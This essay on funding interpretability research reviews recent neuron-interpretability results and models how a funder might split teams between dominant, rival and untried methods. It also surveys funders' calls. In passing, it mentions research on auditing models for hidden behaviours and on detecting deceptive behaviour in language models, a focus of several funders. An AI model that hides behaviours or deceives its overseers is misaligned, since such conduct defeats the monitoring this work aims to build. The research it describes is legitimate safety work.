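Goodfire published a technical companion in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many specialised blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

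Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. The researchers still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

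The 95% figure would be less impressive in an audit, where the events of interest are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. The judge will flag about 51 of every 1,000 passages, and only about one of those flags will be correct.

The rise in loss may also matter more than it seems. With the earlier reconstruction figures, a 2.9% rise takes the loss from 2.0 to about 2.06, which by Bushnaq's measure is like losing about two-thirds of the training compute.

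Eighteen days after the companion appeared, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published a test of whether the result held for other models. The test covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep active to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

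| Family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed for each word or fragment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if researchers could read 97% of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs, about 8,600 would remain unexplained for every word. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looked less sparse once inneratom-ai counted a block of neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Neither result refutes Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, and inneratom-ai plans to test that claim next.

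The most useful evidence for a funder comes from researchers outside Goodfire, which sells interpretability and benefits if it looks achievable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

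Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares neurons with simple baselines and trained tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The detection results are close to the 2025 conclusion about sparse autoencoders, but neurons need no training beyond the model's own.

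These results make single neurons worth studying again, though not in place of everything else. It was reasonable to leave them in 2023 on the evidence of the time, but it was a mistake to treat that evidence as permanent, because it came from particular models studied with particular tools. Some researchers kept working on neurons, and in November 2025 a group at the research organisation Transluce showed that circuits built from them can be both sparse and faithful to the model. A funder following that work could have commissioned a wider retest a year ago.

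### Neural networks were once a dropped approach

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had worked out the main training method and the basic design for image recognition by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations. Graphics chips, developed for video games, suited them well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers reported doing similar work with two processors and four graphics chips.

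In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) remembers when people mocked neural networks as a dead end. Language generation was a niche topic, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. After seeing these reversals, Potts is reluctant to dismiss any field outright and prefers to judge research claim by claim.

These are the cases people remember, and most abandoned ideas probably deserved to be abandoned. The history is therefore a better argument for spending a little effort to recheck dropped approaches than for continuing to fund them all. It also suggests rechecking them when new tools appear. Graphics chips changed what neural networks could do, and AI agents that can run thousands of small experiments have changed what researchers can learn about neurons. Shone and Dunlap also used the Jacobian lens, which appeared only in July 2026,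 to read what neurons add.

A funder can prepare for this by writing down why it is dropping an approach and what would make it look again:

| Approach | Reason for cutting back | Reason to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Reading single neurons | Most seemed to have no clear meaning | Better tools for describing neurons, or models with a new architecture |
| Detection with sparse autoencoders | Ordinary probes did better | A better way to choose features, or a task with no labeled examples |
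| Training models without superposition | Neurons still had several meanings | A training method that produces simpler circuits |

The last of these has arguably happened already with Gao's sparse models, which pursue a similar aim by different means.

### What a retest costs

Suppose two people can repeat the original test with current models and tools in a month. At $500,000 a year for each researcher, the figure used earlier, the options for one dropped approach are:

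| Plan | Cost a year | When the funder would notice an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | When somebody else publishes it |
| Retest once a year | $83,000 | After about six months on average |
| Keep one researcher on it | $500,000 | Probably within weeks |
| Keep a team of five | $2.5 million | Probably within weeks, with a team ready to expand |

A retest is too short to justify moving every team, but it can show which approaches deserve a full trial. Take the funder with eight teams of five people and two years left. Suppose a dropped approach has a 5% chance of now being 50% more productive than the dominant method. A six-month trial with two teams is worth running only if that chance is at least about one in six, so 5% is too low.

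Suppose a retest detects a real improvement 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A positive result raises the chance of a real improvement from 5% to 30%, which is enough to justify the trial. After accounting for the staff time spent on trials that follow false alarms, the retest gains the funder almost three times the staff time it uses.

A retest is worth running only if at least about 20 months remain, because otherwise the teams have too little time to benefit after the trial. Having AI agents run the retest for free would lower that minimum only to about 17 months, because the trial costs more than the retest. A funder with a two-year deadline should therefore run its retests in the first few months.

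A dropped approach can be revived in time only if someone has kept working on it and other teams can join without a long trial. The small implosion group at Los Alamos made this possible when the plutonium gun failed. An interpretability funder might need to pay only one researcher, at a fifth of the cost of a team, to keep the approach's tools working on each new generation of models.

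## Setting the split: a worked allocation

The funder has eight teams and two years, and its only goal is to end up with a method that reliably finds flaws planted in a model. The dominant method here is the family of tools that treat concepts as directions, mainly steering and probes. Two rivals, which could be natural language autoencoders and circuits in sparse models, already have published results and working tools. The funder also has a list of six ideas that hardly anyone has worked on, such as parameter decomposition.

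One team builds the test, since a better test was worth more than another approach in the earlier example. The other seven need a split, and every share below follows from these assumptions:

| Approach | Chance that it can work at all | Team-years for a 63% chance of success, if it can | Time a team loses by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant method | 50% | 6 | None |
| Each of two rivals | 20% | 2 | 3 months |
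| Each of six untried ideas | 10% | 2 | 6 months |

Except for the time lost, the figures for the dominant method and the rivals come from the earlier example. The 10% is a guess, lower than the rivals' figure because nobody has shown that these ideas produce anything. For now, I assume that the approaches succeed or fail independently.

### The first split

The funder reviews every approach at month nine. An approach that can work has an 80% chance of looking promising by then, and one that can't work has a 20% chance. A promising result raises the dominant method's chance of working from 50% to 80%, a rival's from 20% to 50%, and an untried idea's from 10% to 31%. A poor result lowers these chances to 20%, 6% and 3%, respectively. Any team that changes approach at the review loses three months.

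| Teams on the dominant method, rivals and untried ideas | Chance of a working method, no review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 0, 0 | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| 5, 2, 0 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 53.3% | 59.0% |
| 3, 2, 2 | 52.1% | 59.5% |

If the funder never reviews the split, the best one is five teams on the dominant method and one on each rival. A review makes it worthwhile to give one team to an untried idea, because the funder can reassign that team if the idea looks poor and add more teams if it looks good. A second untried idea gains another half a point, which is too little to matter with inputs this rough. The review matters more than the exact split. A funder who starts with every team on the dominant method but is willing to move them at month nine does better than one who diversifies and never reviews the split.

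Four, two and one is a reasonable first split. If the new test lets the funder pick a working method 90% of the time when one exists, the 59% chance falls to 53%.

### What would move teams

The first date is month three. By then, two members of the test team have retested three dropped approaches, spending a month on each. If one of these approaches does well, the untried team and one team from the dominant method give it a six-month trial, which ends in time for the main review.

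At month nine the teams move according to the results:

| Looks promising at month nine | How likely | Where the seven teams go | Chance of a working method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dominant method | 17% | All seven on it | 68% |
| The dominant method and one rival | 16% | Four on it, three on the rival | 77% |
| Only one rival | 16% | Five on the rival, two stay on the dominant method | 54% |
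| Both rivals and nothing else | 4% | Four on one, three on the other | 71% |
| Only the untried idea | 6% | Four on it, the other three stay where they are | 39% |
| Nothing | 17% | One on each of the five ideas left, two stay | 27% |

Other combinations make up the remaining quarter. Funders are most likely to get the last row wrong, because the natural response to a bad review is to give everybody more time. Making no change would leave a 22% chance. The comparison of first splits left out these new starts, so it slightly understates the review's value.

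Moving a team gets harder to justify after month nine. A team that moves at month nine has 12 useful months left instead of 15, so its work must be worth at least 25% more per month after the move. That figure rises to 50% at month 15 and 100% at month 18, and from month 21 a move leaves no useful months. A second review at month 15 is worth holding, but after month 18 the funder should mostly leave teams alone and prepare to choose.

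### One, two and eight years

| Deadline | Dominant method | Rivals | Untried ideas | Retests | Building the test | Chance of a working method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62.5% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 37% |
| 2 years | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3% | 9.5% | 59% |
| 8 years | 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 4% | 8.5% | 79% |

Only the two-year row includes a review. With one year, a team on an untried idea would have six months left after learning the method and building its tools, and a retest would come too late for a trial to follow it. With eight years, two teams can do 16 team-years of work on the dominant method, and a third team would add little. Three teams can then take two untried ideas each and spend four years on each idea. The shares are averages over the whole period, so a funder with eight years should start with more untried ideas than the table shows and finish with fewer.

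The share for retests is small in every row because retests take little time. It covers the retests and one researcher who keeps the tools of a dropped approach working.

The two-year split is fairly safe if the estimated deadline is wrong. If the deadline is one year away, the split gives a 35% chance instead of 37%. If the deadline is eight years away, the funder will have many opportunities to revise the split.

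### Which assumption matters most

This table leaves out reviews because they complicate the comparison. It starts from the best split without them, which was five, two and none, and each row changes one assumption.

| Changed assumption | Best split | Points lost by keeping 5, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each rival has a 10% chance | 5, 2, 0 | 0 |
| The dominant method has an 80% chance | 6, 1, 0 | Less than 1 |
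| The dominant method and both rivals share a premise that is 50% likely | 5, 0, 2 | 2 |
| Each untried idea has a 20% chance | 2, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Each rival has a 40% chance | 3, 4, 0 | 4 |
| The dominant method has a 20% chance | 1, 4, 2 | 6 |
| Other organisations already have 12 teams on the dominant method | 0, 4, 3 | 9 |

The best split depends most on what other researchers are working on. This helps a funder, who can find out roughly how many people work on a method but can only guess at the chance that an untried idea will work. That guess is also close to the value at which the split would change. Even without a review, the first untried idea deserves a team once its chance of working passes about 11%.

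### When the field is already concentrated

In the last row, 12 teams elsewhere work on the dominant method and nobody works on anything else. Those teams alone have a 49% chance of success, just under the method's limit of 50%.

If the funder adds all seven teams to the dominant method, the chance rises to 50%. The split that would be best for a funder acting alone gives 61%, and putting two teams on each rival and one on each of three untried ideas gives 70%. A planner who controlled all 19 teams would put seven on the dominant method, four on the rivals and eight on untried ideas, for a 74% chance. So this funder should put none of its teams on the dominant method, even though the best split of the whole field would put over a third there.

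The funder should put no teams on the dominant method while at least five teams elsewhere work on it. If that number falls to four, one of the funder's teams should join them. Arb's 2025 count included about 335 people on agendas that depend on directions, the equivalent of 67 teams of five, so a real funder is probably far from that point. But outside teams count toward the five only if they share the funder's goal and publish what they find. A company that uses steering to audit its own unreleased model may produce nothing others can use.

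### Three people with different answers

A laboratory lead has models to release and needs useful work before the deadline. Suppose four teams must use the dominant method for audits and monitoring throughout. The first split stays the same, but those four teams can't move at month nine. The chance of a working method falls only from 59% to 58%, so a lead can protect the everyday work without giving up much of the search. Diverting the other four teams would hurt the search more, and those are the teams that urgent requests will tend to absorb.

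The alternatives to the dominant method should be approaches that outsiders can't pursue, such as natural language autoencoders for an unreleased model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells researchers to choose problems by comparative advantage and looks for comparatively neglected areas of safety. A commenter on it thought the plan particularly suited a large laboratory, because it has the resources to work through a series of proxy tasks. A laboratory can use temporary researchers for its smallest bets. For example, the improved Jacobian lens came from a fellowship project at Anthropic, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe.

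A funder who can fill gaps should start from the concentrated case and ask what one more team would add, regardless of which split would be best for the whole field. The risk is that other funders will fill the same gap.

A single researcher can't diversify and loses all the time it takes to switch. With two years left, switching to a rival approach leaves 21 productive months out of 24, so the new work must be worth 14% more per month to make up for the lost time. For an untried idea, it must be worth 33% more. With one year left, those figures rise to 33% and 100%. If the researcher's first work in a new subject is also worth 20% less, as the pivot penalty suggests it might be, the 14% rises to 43%.

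In the concentrated field, a researcher who leaves the dominant method for a rival approach that no one is working on adds more than 20 times as much to the field's chance of success as one who stays. The obstacle is that the researcher loses months learning the new approach, while the field gets most of the benefit. A researcher considering the switch should ask a funder to cover those months. They should also look for a rival that already has tools and a few people, because one person working alone may be too few for an approach to produce anything.

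### How funders divide their calls

Funders of interpretability research mostly state preferences and conditions in their calls for proposals, not percentages. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed 21 research areas in its 2025 request for proposals in technical AI safety, *TAIS RFP*. It put a star beside its favourite areas and a dagger beside those where it would set a high bar. The foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million on the whole call over five months, on grants ranging from small sums for computing to seed money for new organisations. It also welcomed people who had barely thought about the subject.

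Open Philanthropy gave a star to using a model's internals for practical goals, on condition that applicants compare their method with the best one that doesn't use the internals. It gave no mark to finding features, where it wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape" and preferred proposals that differed substantially from existing techniques. It gave a dagger to designing more transparent models, because the topic had attracted more interest than its results justified and because the foundation thought it might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal.

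That was an honest reason, but marking the topic with a dagger now looks a little unlucky. Within the year, Leo Gao presented models trained with sparse weights as some of the best evidence that full understanding is possible. Most proposals in the area may have been poor, so one success doesn't show that the bar was wrong. But it does suggest that a funder who can't judge a topic should pay someone who can, or fund one small project there, before rejecting nearly every proposal.

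Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, ran something closer to the trial in the worked example. Its 2026 interpretability pilot offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, and the funder said it might invest much more if it saw signs of meaningful progress. Applicants could choose from a wide range of methods to pursue a narrow goal, detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering them away from it. Work on the training objective of sparse autoencoders was out of scope unless it measured the effect on monitoring or steering. Schmidt Sciences also welcomed some negative results, particularly evidence that ordinary training consistently beats steering based on interpretability.

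The pilot's progress meetings are explicitly not evaluative, so Schmidt Sciences seems to plan to make its big decision after the grants end. That should make grantees more candid, but it delays the decision. If the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a three-year project has a 51% chance of finishing before it. If the yearly chance is 50%, that falls to 12.5%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, explicitly applies the gap-filling rule. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, it says it deliberately focused on areas it thinks the safety community underrates. Its Alignment Project fund covers all of alignment. The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and supported 60, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and the £27 million available works out at about £450,000 a project. Any funder's list of gaps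 will partly reflect what its own staff know, and AISI admits that its agenda goes into more detail on some areas than others, with many of the questions about how people can oversee stronger AI systems.

UK AISI's *Interpretability* page comes closest to stating a split between old and new work. It sorts most of its questions into ten established problems and seven on which the institute knows of no prior work, so 41% of the sorted questions are new. The established problems include making sparse autoencoders more efficient to train and fixing their known flaws. Schmidt Sciences would have excluded this work unless it included a practical test. The 41% is a share of questions rather than of a budget, but it is much closer to the eight-year row than to the two-year one. A similar programme is unlikely to run in 2026, so the institute will find it hard to act quickly on a first round of results.

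All three funders are interested in detecting lies or deception. Schmidt Sciences built its pilot around deception, AISI lists lie detection first, and Open Philanthropy was especially interested in probes that track whether a statement is true. Each choice is sensible, given that Arb counted only 10 to 50 people working on lie detectors in 2025. If all three calls succeed, though, the area won't be neglected for long, so the next funder should check whether it still needs more funding before adding to it.

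### Signs that an allocation is failing

A funder can use its own assumptions to check whether the reviews are working. In the worked example, each rival looks poor at month nine 68% of the time and the untried idea 74% of the time, so all three should look promising only about 3% of the time. A funder that drops nothing at month nine is much more likely to have been too lenient than very lucky.

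Dropping all three alternatives is less alarming, because it should happen about a third of the time. The chance that three successive groups all fail their first review is only 4%, so if that happens, the funder should suspect a problem with the review. The trials may be too short for methods that develop slowly, or the passing score may suit only the dominant method.

Approaches that differ only in name are harder to notice, because a list of them looks varied. The Jacobian lens already has two named variants, the R-lens and the J++ lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain that the J++ lens includes the R-lens improvement. Both variants are useful refinements of one approach, and a problem that makes one of the three lenses fail will probably make them all fail. In the worked example, if the two rivals and the untried idea were really one rival with three teams, the chance of a working method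 without a review would be 49%, not the 53% the funder believed.

Open Philanthropy guarded against this well, at least for work on features, by requiring applicants to say which blind spot or limitation of the existing technique they meant to tackle. A funder can also check a portfolio against the way Sharkey and colleagues divide the field. Some researchers break a network into parts and ask what each part does, while others start with a concept and look for the parts that represent it. The first approach has three steps: splitting the network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. If every project in a portfolio proposes a new way of splitting and none works on validation, the portfolio is less varied than the project titles suggest.

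The last sign is a review whose result wouldn't change anybody's mind. The DeepMind team's reconstruction scores had this problem, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives no level of error that would have been good enough. A funder can catch this before the work starts by writing down what it will do at each score. If the plan is the same for high and low scores, the review adds nothing, and the funder in the example is back to a 53% chance instead of 59%.
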